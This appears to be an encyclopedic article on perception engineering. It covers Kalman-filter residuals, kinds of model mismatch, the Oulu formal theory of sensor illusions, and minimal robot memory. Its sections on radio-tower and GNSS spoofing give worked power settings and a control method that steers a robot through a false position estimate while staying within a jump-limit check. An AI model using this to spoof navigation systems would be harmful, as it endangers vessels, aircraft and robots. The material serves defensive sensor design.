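# Perception as engineering: designing sensing and inference for agents whose models are wrong

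## How an agent's picture of the world comes to differ from the world

In robotics and artificial intelligence, perception means turning sensor signals into a usable account of an agent's surroundings. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, an aircraft on autopilot, or a program that reads messages and calls software tools. It combines partial, noisy signals with assumptions about what sort of world would produce them, and acts on the conclusion. If the assumptions are wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too, sometimes badly, and sometimes with no outward sign of error.

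### The loop of sensing, predicting, correcting and acting

Suppose a small drone is flying over a level yard. A range sensor on its belly sends a pulse downward, times the echo and reports a distance. The *state* is the set of facts about the agent and its surroundings that matter for its task. To keep the arithmetic short, the state here is a single number, the drone's height above the ground. An *observation* is what the sensor delivers at one moment. The *sensor model* is the drone's assumption about which observations each state produces, for example that a reading equals the height give or take 10 cm. The *agent's model* consists of the sensor model, an assumption about motion (a command to descend half a metre lowers the drone by half a metre, give or take 18 cm for gusts) and the tacit assumption that the yard is level.

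Suppose the drone's current *estimate*, its conclusion about the state with a stated uncertainty, is 10 m give or take 9 cm. (Each "give or take" is a standard deviation, so about two thirds of errors fall inside it.) The drone commands a descent of half a metre and predicts that it will be at 9.5 m give or take 20 cm. The uncertainty is larger because gusts add to it. The sensor then reads 9.7 m. The observation minus the prediction, here +20 cm, is the *residual*, which much of the literature calls the innovation.

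The standard method weights the prediction and the sensor reading in inverse proportion to their squared uncertainties. These are 0.04 for the prediction and 0.01 for the sensor, so the estimate moves by 0.04/0.05, or four fifths, of the residual, to 9.66 m, and its uncertainty falls back to 9 cm. This estimate is a little higher than the planned altitude, so the drone commands a slightly steeper descent, and the loop starts again.

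The correction is a case of Bayes' rule. For each possible height of the drone, the rule multiplies the probability of that height before the reading by the probability of the reading at that height, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Heights that fit both the prediction and the reading end up most probable. Thrun (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms in Robotics*, describes robots that keep a distribution over their possible positions. In one of his examples, a robot in a symmetrical corridor keeps two candidate locations until it enters a room and the readings there rule one out. When motion is linear and the noise is bell-shaped, the rule reduces to the arithmetic above, which is the Kalman filter of 1960.

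The agent needs both halves of the loop, prediction and sensing. Prediction alone is dead reckoning, and the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the usual reasons it fails in the section *Agents Modeling the World*: a wheel slips or its diameter is slightly off, and the errors add up until the position estimate is useless. If the agent relies only on sensing, it loses everything it knew a moment ago.

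Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the states in the model, so a possibility that the designer left out gets none, whatever the readings. Rescaling also hides a bad fit. If every height explains a reading poorly, all the products are tiny, but rescaling makes them sum to one, so the result looks like an ordinary distribution. The sum of the products before rescaling is the probability that the model gave to that reading, so a designer who wants a warning of a bad fit has to keep that number.

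### Kinds of mismatch

*Model mismatch* is any difference between the agent's model and how the world and the sensors really behave. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely using two models, one inside the agent and one outside it that stands for reality. The paper acknowledges that the second is also a model, so designers can list only the mismatches they are able to describe. The list below, worded for the drone, is therefore a working list and may be incomplete.

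- Wrongly sized noise: the sensor model allows for a scatter of 10 cm, and over wet grass the readings scatter by 40.
- Constant bias: a bad calibration makes every reading half a metre too long.
- Wrong motion model: the drone carries a load that its model leaves out, and sinks farther at each step than predicted.
- A missing variable: the model has no term for the height of whatever lies below, and the drone passes over a parked van.
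- A changed world: the drone's map shows an empty yard, and since the survey someone has put up scaffolding.
- Unfamiliar input: fog returns the pulse from mid-air, a kind of echo that nobody recorded when building the sensor model.
- False signals sent on purpose (*spoofing*): someone blocks the pulse and sends back another, timed to imitate a greater distance.
- A wrong assumption about the whole situation: the drone's software is set up for a flight over a yard, while the drone sits strapped to a test rig and a simulator supplies the readings.

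The entries overlap. The van is a missing variable if the model never allowed for objects on the ground, and a changed world if the model had a map that is now out of date. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of computer-controlled physical systems and finds that different research communities use the same terms differently. The traditional division is between aleatoric uncertainty (variation in the world itself) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about it), but the survey points out that bad weather can fall under either, depending on whether the designer modelled it properly.

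Sorting errors by cause is still useful when the causes need different corrections. *TRIAGE* (2026), a work on robot control, separates corrupted measurements from errors in the model of the robot's dynamics, which can arise when mass or friction changes or an actuator drifts, because a single uncertainty score mixes the two together. A drone should rely more on its predictions when a sensor is noisy, but less when it carries a load its model doesn't include.

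Unfamiliar input is the typical problem for learned perception. Williams (2025), in *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, shows road scenes in which haze and snow may have caused YOLOv8, a neural network that detects objects in pictures, to miss vehicles. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), which reports on a robot-perception competition with five tracks, found that in every track systems were highly accurate on data like their training data but noticeably less reliable when the sensors degraded, the viewpoint changed or the system was moved to another kind of robot.

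### Mismatch that shows in the residuals and mismatch that does not

Engineers cannot compare a running system's estimate with the truth, so they compare its predictions with sensor readings and call the differences residuals. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains that a larger residual than expected may mean a fault or an attack. If the drone's model is right, its residuals should average zero, scatter by about 22 cm (the combined uncertainty of prediction and sensor) and show no pattern from one to the next. A mismatch between the model and the world is visible only if it makes the residuals depart from these expectations.

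A wrong assumption about sensor noise shows up in a Kalman filter's residuals, but someone has to check them. If the drone's readings actually scatter by 40 cm, its residuals scatter by about 55 cm instead of 22, and its estimates are off by about 33 cm. The filter still reports an uncertainty of 9 cm, because it computes that figure from the assumed noise and not from the readings.

The effect of a constant model error can be calculated exactly. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, examines what weather forecasters learn by averaging the corrections that observations make to a biased forecast, and his formulas also apply to the drone. If the motion model errs by an amount *b* at each step, and the filter corrects its prediction by a fraction *K* of each residual (0.8 here), the residuals settle at an average of −*b*/*K*. Suppose the unmodelled load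 makes the drone sink 8 cm farther per step than predicted. The readings are then 10 cm below the predictions on average, while the corrected estimate is only 2 cm too high. Single residuals normally scatter by 22 cm, so one is not enough to detect the load, but the mean of a hundred scatters by only about 2 cm, so the 10 cm offset is clear.

If the error is in the sensor instead, with a perfect motion model and readings half a metre too long, the same formulas give an average residual of zero and an estimate that is wrong by the full half metre, because each correction moves the estimate towards the biased readings until the two agree. If the fault begins in mid-flight, the average residual is 50 cm at the first faulty reading, then 10 cm, then 2 cm, and is soon too small to distinguish from the noise. Even without a fault, a residual of 50 cm or more occurs about once in forty readings.

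Better software cannot find model errors that don't show up in an agent's observations. Bach proves that repeated correction can remove all the model bias that does show up, but that for linear dynamics no method can identify the rest from those observations alone. His experiments with a simplified nonlinear model of the atmosphere suggest that the main conclusions carry over to nonlinear systems. Finding the hidden errors requires another sensor or outside information.

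In May 2022 an Airbus A320 approached Paris-Charles de Gaulle in heavy rain, using vertical guidance based on air pressure. This guidance depends on the local reference pressure, and air traffic control gave the crew 1011 hPa when the true value was 1001. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the French accident investigators' report, the aircraft flew about 280 feet below the published path and parallel to it, and came within 6 feet of the ground nearly a nautical mile short of the runway. Neither the aircraft's instruments nor the controllers' tools were designed to detect this type of error. The aircraft did have a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly and recorded the 6-foot figure, but the ground-proximity system, working as designed, gave no alert. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on which comparisons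 designers have built into the system.

How clearly a missing variable shows up in the residuals also depends on how fast it changes. The drone's model leaves out the height of the surface below it. When the drone crosses the edge of the van, the reading drops by 2 m, about nine times the normal scatter. If the drone instead flies level over ground that rises by 1 cm per step, after 500 steps its estimate of its height above the take-off point is 5 m too low. Yet the average residual over that stretch is just over 1 cm, about as large as chance alone would produce.

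A mismatch between an agent's model and the world may go undetected until the agent happens to take an action that reveals it. LaValle and colleagues describe a robot mapping two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. A second robot, absent from the first one's model, parks in the doorway. The first robot maps one closed room, and every reading fits its model. The mismatch is revealed only if the second robot leaves and the first comes back, because a square on the map then changes from wall to floor, which the model does not allow.

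How much error the model allows also matters, and choosing it involves a trade-off. In another of their examples, a robot stands still while the landmark from which it measures its position moves. If the robot's model fixes exactly how far each command takes it, no position can explain the new reading, and the contradiction is plain. If the model lets the robot end up anywhere, the reading fits, and the robot concludes that it has moved. Thrun notes that most probabilistic robots use quite crude models and compensate with extra uncertainty, and that in practice they survive mild violations of their assumptions. That is a good reason to add uncertainty, but allowing more error also lets more wrong readings pass as normal.

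*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who knows the machine, its controller and its detector completely. In some systems, such an attacker can drive the estimate away from the truth without limit while keeping every residual (the difference between measured and predicted sensor readings) within its permitted bounds.

### Perception as a design problem

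LaValle and colleagues at the University of Oulu use "perception engineering" to mean deliberately creating illusions, in which one agent alters another's surroundings to change what the other perceives. The term is equally apt for the opposite task of designing sensing and inference that are hard to fool, which uses the same mathematics.

In that second sense, the designer chooses the sensors, the agent's model, the inference that combines them, and the response, which is what the agent does with an estimate, including when the estimate is in doubt. Choosing the first three for accuracy and leaving the response to someone else seldom works. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains that this approach would be right if the best action always came from first finding the best model of the world and then acting on it. Most control problems can't be split this way,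 and there is usually no best model apart from what the agent will do with it.

The harm an error does depends on the task, as with the drone over rising ground. Its estimate is wrong by 5 m as a height above the take-off point but correct as a distance to the grass below. That error is harmless when the drone lands, but could destroy it when it flies under a power line whose height the map gives relative to the take-off point. The half-metre sensor bias matters little at cruising height but is serious on landing if the drone brakes according to its estimated height, because it would reach the ground at a speed meant for half a metre up. The designer could buy a better range sensor, or she could put a contact switch in the landing legs and have the drone descend slowly over the last two metres until the switch closes. With the switch, the bias would hardly matter, even though the estimate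 would be no more accurate.

The Paris approach fits this reading. The crew broke off the first landing because their altimeters showed the minimum altitude and they still did not have the view of the runway they needed. A rule about how to respond limited the damage from an error they did not know about. According to BEA, the danger probably went unnoticed for a long time because most approaches used the instrument landing system, in which radio beams from the ground define the descent path whatever the altimeter setting. Satellite approaches with barometric guidance are now replacing many of these. The altimeters are no worse than they were, but approaches now depend on them more, and BEA expects the safety of approaches in Europe to decline substantially by 2030 unless policy clearly changes direction.

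## When a sensing system is fooled without noticing

The Airbus crew approaching Paris read a false altitude that agreed with everything the aircraft's systems checked it against. To design against such errors, an engineer needs a definition that separates them from plain ignorance and from errors an agent can catch by itself. LaValle and colleagues give one, though they wrote it for people who want to create illusions. The definition is part of ILLUSIVE, a project whose main aim was a theory of virtual reality. The European Research Council funded the project with about 2.5 million euros from August 2021 to July 2026, according to the University of Oulu's *ILLUSIVE* page. Most of the experiments in CORDIS's *Foundations of Perception Engineering*, the project's progress report up to July 2024, were on people. The work on fooling robots consists mainly of mathematics, worked examples, simulations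 and an earlier demonstration with a vacuum cleaner.

### What counts as an illusion

The outside model that represents reality has its own states, which the Oulu papers call universe states, and its own description of what the sensors actually output. Three relations connect the agent's estimate to reality.

The *correspondence relation* pairs each state in the agent's model with the universe states it correctly describes. For the drone, the state "9.5 m up" corresponds to every universe state in which the drone is 9.5 m above the ground, whatever the weather or the colour of the grass. The *model relation* pairs each estimate with the model states it leaves open. The *reality relation* combines the two by pairing each estimate with every universe state that corresponds to at least one of the model states the estimate leaves open.

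Let ι be an estimate, x a state in the agent's model and ω a state of the universe. Then (ι, ω) is in the reality relation R if, for some x, (ι, x) is in the model relation M and (x, ω) is in the correspondence relation C. An estimate is *plausible* if M pairs it with at least one model state. A plausible estimate is an *illusion* if (ι, ω) is not in R.

An agent has an illusion only when its estimate leaves some states open and all of them are wrong. If a drone is at 9.5 m, the estimate "somewhere between 5 and 15 m" is vague, but it is not an illusion because it includes the true state. An estimate that rules out every state is not an illusion either. It means that the observations contradict the model, which software can check for.

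Under this definition, an illusion can arise without a deceiver. The drone that flew over gently rising ground had an illusion about its height above the take-off point, though nobody had arranged it. For deliberate cases, the theory defines a *producer* as an agent that changes the surroundings of another agent, the *receiver*, in order to change the receiver's estimate. The producer must act through the receiver's sensors, so the theory covers a lie told to a person or a false message sent to a software agent, but not tampering with the receiver's software or memory. LaValle and colleagues begin with a producer that knows everything: the universe state and the receiver's sensors, estimate and rule for choosing actions. An engineer defending the receiver can treat this producer as the worst case.

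When estimates are probabilities, the designer also has to decide when a reading counts as implausible. A Kalman filter's bell curve gives every height some probability, so it never strictly rules a reading out. LaValle and colleagues suggest a threshold on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the estimate that the latest reading would suggest on its own with the agent's prediction. For the drone's ordinary reading of 9.7 m against a prediction of 9.5 m, the divergence is 0.8. It is 3.4 for a reading half a metre off the prediction and about 50 for the 2 m drop at the edge of the van. The choice of threshold also determines which wrong estimates count as illusions and which as detected errors.

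### Where the mismatch has to be

Suppose an agent takes a single sensor reading. Let h be the sensor mapping that the agent assumes, h̄ the real one, and α(ω) the state in the agent's model that truly describes the universe state ω. If h̄(ω) = h(α(ω)) for every ω, the agent cannot have an illusion. Every reading is the one that the model assigns to the true state, so the true state is always among those that the model says could have produced the reading.

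If the actual and assumed sensor mappings differ at the true state ω, the agent receives a reading that its model does not assign to ω. Because the assumed mapping gives each state only one reading, the agent excludes ω from the set of states it considers possible. If that set is empty, the agent can detect the mismatch; otherwise, the set contains only wrong states, and the agent experiences an illusion.

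A sensing system can be fooled even when its sensor works perfectly. The real mapping from state to reading depends on everything between the two, including transmitters, air, reflections and other people's equipment. A change in any of these can make the real mapping differ from the one built into the system's model.

A wrong motion model can also produce an illusion over several steps, even when the sensing is faultless. Suppose a robot is in a corridor with a door every five metres, and its sensor reports only "door" or "no door". The robot starts at a door and tries to drive to the next one, but its wheels spin and it doesn't move. The sensor correctly reports a door, as the model predicted, but the position estimate is five metres out because the prediction ruled out the true position before the reading arrived.

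### Three radio towers

LaValle and colleagues give the example of a receiver that finds its position from the strength of radio signals. Under the inverse-square law, a tower that transmits at power r produces an intensity of r/d² at distance d. The receiver assumes that every tower transmits at power 1, so it calculates its distance from a tower as one over the square root of the intensity.

If a tower 2 units away transmits at power 1, as the receiver assumes, its signal arrives with intensity 1/4 and the receiver correctly computes a distance of 2. If the producer doubles the power, the intensity is 1/2 and the receiver computes 1.41. In general, a tower at true distance d appears to be at distance d′ if its power is (d/d′)².

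At power 4, the intensity at the receiver reaches 1. The receiver in the example treats any intensity at or above the assumed power as out of range, so no state explains the reading at power 4 or higher. LaValle and colleagues added this rule to the receiver. Without it, the receiver would accept the formula's result, a distance of 1 or less.

With one tower, the receiver can only place itself somewhere on a circle, and the producer can make that circle almost any size. Three towers normally fix a single point. Suppose the towers are at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the receiver is at (1,1), and the producer wants the estimate to be (2,1). The power each tower needs is its squared distance from the true position divided by its squared distance from the false one.

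| Tower | Squared distance from (1,1) | Squared distance from (2,1) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| (4,0) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| (0,4) | 10 | 13 | 0.77 |

With these powers the three circles meet exactly at (2,1), and nothing in the readings distinguishes this case from an honest one.

Changing one tower alone seldom fools the receiver. If the producer sets only the tower at (4,0) to power 2, the receiver computes distances of 1.41 from (0,0) and 2.24 from (4,0). These add up to 3.65, but the towers are 4 apart, so the circles do not meet. The receiver can detect the interference because no position fits the readings.

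This protection has a gap. Two unaltered towers leave two candidate positions, mirror images across the line through the towers, and the receiver normally uses the third tower to choose between them. For example, the towers at (4,0) and (0,4) leave (1,1) and (3,3). If the producer sets the tower at (0,0) to exactly 1/9, its circle passes through (3,3) instead of (1,1), so all three signals fit a false position even though only one transmitter has changed. Each of the other towers also has one such value. A fourth tower would close the gap, because three unaltered towers that are not in a line leave only one candidate.

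### How much room an illusion has

Two measures in the theory describe how easy an illusion is to maintain. The *plausibility robustness* of a plausible reading is the radius of the largest ball around it that contains only plausible readings. A producer can let the readings stray by less than this distance without the receiver facing a contradiction. The *forced-fusion magnitude* of an implausible reading is its distance to the nearest plausible one, which is the smallest correction that would restore the illusion. The name comes from research on virtual reality, where a mismatch between the senses can make users ill.

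Suppose the receiver at (1,1) uses only the towers at (0,0) and (4,0). Its distance readings are 1.41 and 3.16. Circles with these radii around the towers meet as long as the readings add up to at least 4 and differ by no more than 4. The smallest change that takes the readings to the edge of this range lowers both by 0.29. This is a distance of 0.41 in the plane of possible readings, which is the plausibility robustness. If the readings are instead 1.5 and 1.5, the circles don't meet. The nearest pair of readings whose circles do meet is 2 and 2, which gives a forced-fusion magnitude of 0.71.

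Adding the tower at (0,4) makes the plausibility robustness zero. The receiver now has three readings, but a position in the plane has only two coordinates, so the plausible triples form a surface in three-dimensional space. The surface has no thickness, so every ball around a plausible triple, however small, contains implausible ones. LaValle and colleagues write that any small perturbation of three towers leads to implausibility. That is true of random changes and of changes to one tower, but a producer that coordinates its changes to all three, as in the table, can stay on the surface.

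A maker of virtual reality wants high robustness, but the designer of a receiver that is hard to fool wants the set of plausible readings to be as small as possible. She shrinks it by adding constraints, each of which rules out some combinations of readings that would otherwise have passed. The constraints must be independent, meaning that nobody can get around several of them with a single act. If one operator sets the power of all three towers, that operator can still make the receiver report any position on the map.

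### The price of tolerance

Ordinary noise would push every reading off a plausible set with no thickness, so a real receiver has to tolerate some disagreement. Suppose it accepts any position whose distances to the three towers are all within 0.3 of the readings. The circles then become rings, and noise of up to 0.3 causes no alarms.

The same tolerance allows new illusions. If the power of the tower at (4,0) alone is changed to 1.5, the exact receiver finds no position. The tolerant one reads a distance of 2.58 from that tower, which rules out the true position, 3.16 away, but positions near (1.4, 0.9) fit all three rings. Any power on this tower between about 1.22 and 1.78 has this effect. Below that range, the rings still contain the true position, so the estimate is vague but not false. Just above it, no position fits all three rings. The false position here is only about 0.4 from the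 true one, but wider rings would let a single tower cause larger errors.

Tolerance in the motion model can do more damage, because it acts again at every step. Most real robots have motion models between the two extremes of the moving-landmark example, an exact model and one that permits any movement. Suppose the model lets a stationary robot slip by 2 cm per step, at ten steps a second. A landmark that creeps by 2 cm per step never contradicts the model, and after a minute the estimate is 12 m out. A per-step tolerance limits how fast the error grows but not its total size. To limit the total, the designer needs a cumulative check, for instance against a wall that the robot can touch.

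When choosing how much allowance to give each check, the designer should start from the harm an undetected error could do. If the robot has to know its position to within half a metre, checks that let a full metre of error go undetected are too loose, however many false alarms they prevent. But making every allowance as small as possible would stop the robot whenever a wheel slipped, and it would get little done. When no setting keeps both the error and the number of false alarms acceptable, the designer has to change the sensors.

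### Steering a robot through its position estimate

A producer can use a false estimate to move a robot to a place the producer chooses. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) treats this as a control problem. Its receiver also locates itself using three towers, but the sensor model divides the power by one plus the squared distance, so the numbers above do not apply. In the simulations, the receiver starts at (20,30) and its goal is (40,40). At each step it covers three tenths of its estimated remaining distance. The producer aims to have the receiver end up at (0,0) while estimating its position as (40,40).

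Exactly one set of tower powers creates each false position that the producer might want, so the producer can choose the false position directly and work out the powers afterwards. This leaves a linear system made up of the receiver's true position and its estimated distance from the goal. A standard linear-quadratic regulator drives both to their targets while minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors and squared interventions. Since the receiver always heads from its estimated position towards its goal, the producer has to make that estimated position lie beyond (40,40) so that the receiver turns back towards (0,0).

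The simulated receiver reached its supposed goal after 31 steps. Medici and colleagues then added a modest check that limited how far its estimate could jump from one step to the next. The producer now planned ten steps ahead and kept every change within the limit. It still succeeded, but took 64 steps, about twice as many.

These assumptions heavily favour the producer. It knows the receiver's true position, estimate and control rule, it sets all three towers freely, and the sensors have no noise. The receiver's only defence against spoofing is the jump limit. Medici and colleagues do not study producers with limited knowledge or receivers with uncertain sensors, which they leave to future work. Their result shows that the problem can be solved in principle, but it is little evidence of how often anyone could spoof a real machine this way.

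The jump limit checks only how far the estimate moves, not whether the robot commanded that move. Between start and finish, the receiver commands a net movement of 20 units left and 30 down, but its estimate moves 20 right and 10 up. Counting wheel turns would reveal the contradiction, unless the producer could falsify the count too. LaValle and colleagues judge sensors embedded in the body the hardest to spoof, though not immune. Sound can disturb the tiny vibrating parts of an inertial sensor, and a robot on a rack can turn its wheels without going anywhere.

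### A vacuum cleaner in a smaller room

The physical demonstration used much simpler means. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle, 2019) used a Neato Botvac D5, a robot vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor and a range finder, and treated its software as unknown. A person held a piece of cardboard against the bumper wherever the robot was meant to detect a wall. Everything else, including carpets and thresholds, was real. The robot mapped a smaller room than the one it was in and, according to LaValle and colleagues, reported that it had finished cleaning.

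The cardboard only partly fooled the range finder, which still measured some of the real walls farther away. The robot marked the areas it could see but not enter as impassable. This disagreement between two of its sensors did not expose the trick, probably because a household robot has to allow for obstacles that a range finder misses, such as low sills or glass, and a bump where no wall is visible could be one of these. The published evidence is two maps, one with the cardboard and one without, and no count of attempts. This shows that the trick can work on a commercial product, but not how reliably.

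The robot apparently treats an area as blocked when the bump sensor triggers, regardless of what the range finder measures. That is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but it lets anyone who controls the bump sensor reduce the area the robot will enter. A vacuum cleaner would leave some floor dusty, but a robot searching a building for survivors could leave a room unsearched. Which sensor the robot should trust when the two disagree depends on which error does more harm.

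Suomalainen and colleagues also explain why knowing a robot's software makes it easier to deceive. The producer can ignore any sensor that the software ignores. If the software uses a range finder only to check whether something is closer than some threshold, a crude signal is enough to fool it. The researchers prove a stronger result for robots whose decision rules form a known, deterministic machine with finitely many internal states. If the producer controls the readings, an algorithm can find a single sequence of them that brings the robot into a chosen internal state from any starting state, or show that no such sequence exists. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of internal states and possible readings.

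An illusion only has to reproduce the differences that the receiver's sensors can detect. Shell and O'Kane (2019) reach this conclusion in *Reality as a simulation of reality*, starting from the problem of testing robots in a laboratory. In one of their examples, a vehicle in a convoy measures only the gaps to the vehicles directly ahead and behind. Two other vehicles can reproduce every reading it would get in a convoy of any length by moving to the right distances at each step. The imitation may run slower than the real convoy, because the paper's definition requires only that the readings match step by step. If the vehicle also had a reliable clock, it could detect the delay.

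LaValle and colleagues point out that an agent which keeps its whole history of actions and observations is the hardest to deceive, since any difference in its past leaves it in a different internal state. Each compression of that history lets more changes go unnoticed. Engineers still compress it because memory and computing time cost money. The project's results, as listed by CORDIS, include a proof that a unique minimal "brain" exists for any well-specified task. A minimal memory is enough for the task as specified, but it may not contain what the agent would need to discover that the specification was wrong. A designer who prunes a robot's memory should therefore ask what evidence against the specification is being deleted.

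### Ships with false positions

Satellite navigation works much like the three towers, but the transmitters are satellites and the receiver uses the signal's travel time instead of its strength. GPS is the best-known of these global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). *Jamming* drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver usually loses its position, and the loss is visible. A spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position without any warning that it is wrong. Only spoofing produces an illusion in the sense defined above, but official reports often count jamming and spoofing together.

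Around the Arabian Peninsula, interference was a recurrent problem in 2025 and a severe one in early 2026. In May 2025, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2025), which advises merchant shipping on security, reported above-normal interference in both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. In early October, MSCIO (2025), a maritime security centre linked to the European Union's naval operation in the region, received a significant number of direct reports of interference from the Persian Gulf in a single week. Military operations began in the region on 28 February 2026, and on 6 March JMIC (2026) described severe spoofing, with positions offset from the true ones. Five days later, JMIC counted more than 600 disruption events, including jamming, in 24 hours. *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), from the University of Texas (UT) Radionavigation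 Laboratory, reports that about 1,000 ships were affected that month. By 3 May, according to JMIC, the interference was sporadic and weaker than in March.

None of these figures measures how many crews were misled. Much of the public evidence comes from the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions to one another. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* describes ships that appeared at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports vessels that seemed to sail in long straight lines towards the strait when they were not. Any navigator with a chart would reject a position at an airport, but an offset of a few hundred metres in open water is harder to notice and, near a shoal or a crowded anchorage, more dangerous.

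*Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the international shipping association BIMCO, warns that attackers have also placed fake AIS echoes near a ship's course to provoke a change of course or speed that suits them. In the Oulu terms, the attackers are the producer, and the crew with its display is the receiver. These attackers need far less knowledge than the all-knowing producer described by Medici and colleagues, because they only have to guess how a careful officer will respond to a vessel ahead. BIMCO advises crews to give what they can see and what the radar shows priority over AIS.

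Most of the other official advice also adds independent constraints. JMIC tells crews to check GPS positions against radar ranges and visual bearings, to compare the electronic chart with secondary navigation systems, and to put more people on the bridge in confined waters. These checks rely on different physics from satellite signals, so one false transmission does not corrupt them all. But the crew needs something to measure against and time to do it. Interference with GPS can also reach instruments that a crew might regard as separate because, as the UT Radionavigation Laboratory notes, GPS synchronises clocks on board and disciplines radar equipment.

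The more variation an automatic check tolerates, the more false readings it can miss. Suomalainen and colleagues mention proposals for drones to test whether their combined sensor readings obey the laws of physics. A position that jumps ten kilometres in a second fails such a test, but one that drifts at the speed of a plausible current may pass. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports a survey in which 27 per cent of respondents were not confident that their systems could easily detect GNSS spoofing. The figure was 20 per cent for jamming and 36 per cent for false AIS signals.

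Forgery would be harder if satellites signed their signals cryptographically and receivers checked the signatures, although a spoofer could still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Much of the equipment in use is far from capable of this. Todd Humphreys of the Texas laboratory says many ships use only the original civil GPS signal, and no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any other. He calls the technology 15 years out of date, and the laboratory says freely available tools make the signal easy to jam or spoof. MSCIO suggested in 2025 that ships might carry an additional satellite receiver. That would help if one receiver failed, but if both use the same old signal, a spoofer can give both the same false position, and their agreement will seem to confirm it.

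## Choosing what to sense and which sensors to combine

Whether adding a sensor, such as a second satellite receiver on a ship, helps an agent depends on what the agent has to know and how its existing sensors can go wrong. The designer should therefore work out which situations the agent must tell apart to do its task before choosing sensors.

### What the agent has to tell apart

A very coarse sensor is sometimes enough. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, look for the least a robot with given sensors must remember to do its job. In one example, a robot starts at the left end of a corridor that runs to the right and then turns upwards. The robot does not know how long either arm is. It can step right or up, and its only sensor gives one bit indicating whether something blocked the last step.

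The robot steps right until a step fails, then up until a step fails, and is now at the far end of the corridor. If it has counted its successful steps, it also knows the length of both arms and its own position, although its sensor measures neither. It infers these from its counts and its model, in which the corridor is L-shaped, every step covers one unit and the robot started at the left-hand end.

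Reaching the end depends on less of that model than reporting a position does, because the robot only has to remember which arm it is in. If its wheels slip once, its count stays one too high, but it still arrives. A box left in the first arm makes the robot fail at both tasks, because it mistakes the box for the corner, tries to go up, hits the wall, and stops. If every corridor has an upward arm at least one step long, the designer can catch this error without another sensor, because an upward step that fails on the first attempt contradicts the model.

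In general, an agent may forget details of its history, the list of all its actions and observations so far, if the summary it keeps is *sufficient*. A summary is sufficient if the old summary, the latest action and the latest observation always determine the new summary. Two histories with the same summary will then continue to share a summary whenever the same actions and observations follow, so the agent can safely forget the details that distinguished them. To serve a task, the summary must also distinguish any two histories that the task treats differently.

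Another of the paper's examples shows why the latest answer may not be a sufficient summary of past observations. A ring-shaped space is divided into regions by gates, and every region has one red gate and one green gate. An observer sees only the colour of each gate a robot crosses and must say whether the robot has kept going in one direction. A robot that keeps going crosses red and green gates alternately, while one that turns back crosses the same gate twice in a row. The answer is yes after both "red, green" and "red, green, red". But if the next gate is green, the robot has turned back in the first case and kept going in the second.

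The observer must therefore also remember the last colour. It needs four memory states: no gate yet, last gate red, last gate green, and turned back. Sakcak and colleagues prove that the observer cannot merge any of them. It does not need the robot's position, the number of regions or the shape of the ring.

A robot that controls its own movement needs less memory if it chooses its actions well. Suppose one motion takes it only through green gates and another only through red ones. If it uses the first motion after each red gate and the second after each green gate, it can never turn back, so it doesn't need the fourth memory state.

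Whether a summary of past readings is sufficient depends on the agent's model. If motion is linear and noise is Gaussian, a Kalman filter's current estimate and its uncertainty contain everything the past readings reveal about the present state. If the drone's range sensor then develops a half-metre bias, the best evidence of the fault is the large residual at the first faulty reading, but a filter that keeps only its estimate discards that residual. A short log of recent residuals takes little memory and preserves this evidence, though a drone with a perfect model would not need it.

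### Deriving a sensor from a plan

In *Towards Task-Level Planning*, Erdmann (1992) asked what sensor a task calls for, whereas designers often start with the sensors they have and ask what a robot can do with them. He noted that it is hard to say what information a task itself requires, because different methods of doing it need different information. For example, a person can put a pencil into a sharpener by watching closely, by touch with eyes shut, by memorising the scene and moving blind, or by stabbing at random until the pencil goes in.

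Erdmann proposed fixing the plan before designing the sensor. The designer assumes perfect sensing but keeps the real uncertainty about movement, and plans backwards from the goal. Planning this way takes much less computation than allowing for imperfect sensing. The plan defines a measure of progress, and the designer works out the states in which each action is sure to make progress. The sensor then only has to indicate, at each moment, an action that makes progress from the robot's actual state. Later work builds mainly on the journal version, *Understanding Action and Sensing by Designing Action-Based Sensors* (Erdmann, 1995).

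His simplest task is to move a point into a disc. The actual velocity may differ from the commanded one by up to a fixed fraction of the commanded speed. If that fraction is one half, the direction of travel can be off by up to 30 degrees, so the point is sure to get closer as long as the robot aims less than 60 degrees away from the direction to the centre. A sensor that reports the nearest of four compass directions is off by at most 45 degrees, so two bits are enough from anywhere in the plane, provided the steps are short. With only three directions, the error can reach 60 degrees, and progress is no longer certain.

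A finer sensor lets the point approach faster. The guaranteed speed of approach, as a fraction of the commanded speed, is one half less than the cosine of the sensor's largest error. This gives 0.21 for four directions, 0.42 for eight and 0.5 for a perfect sensor, so adding a third bit to go from four directions to eight gives most of the possible improvement. Erdmann describes a family of such sensors, ordered by how fast they let the point approach its goal.

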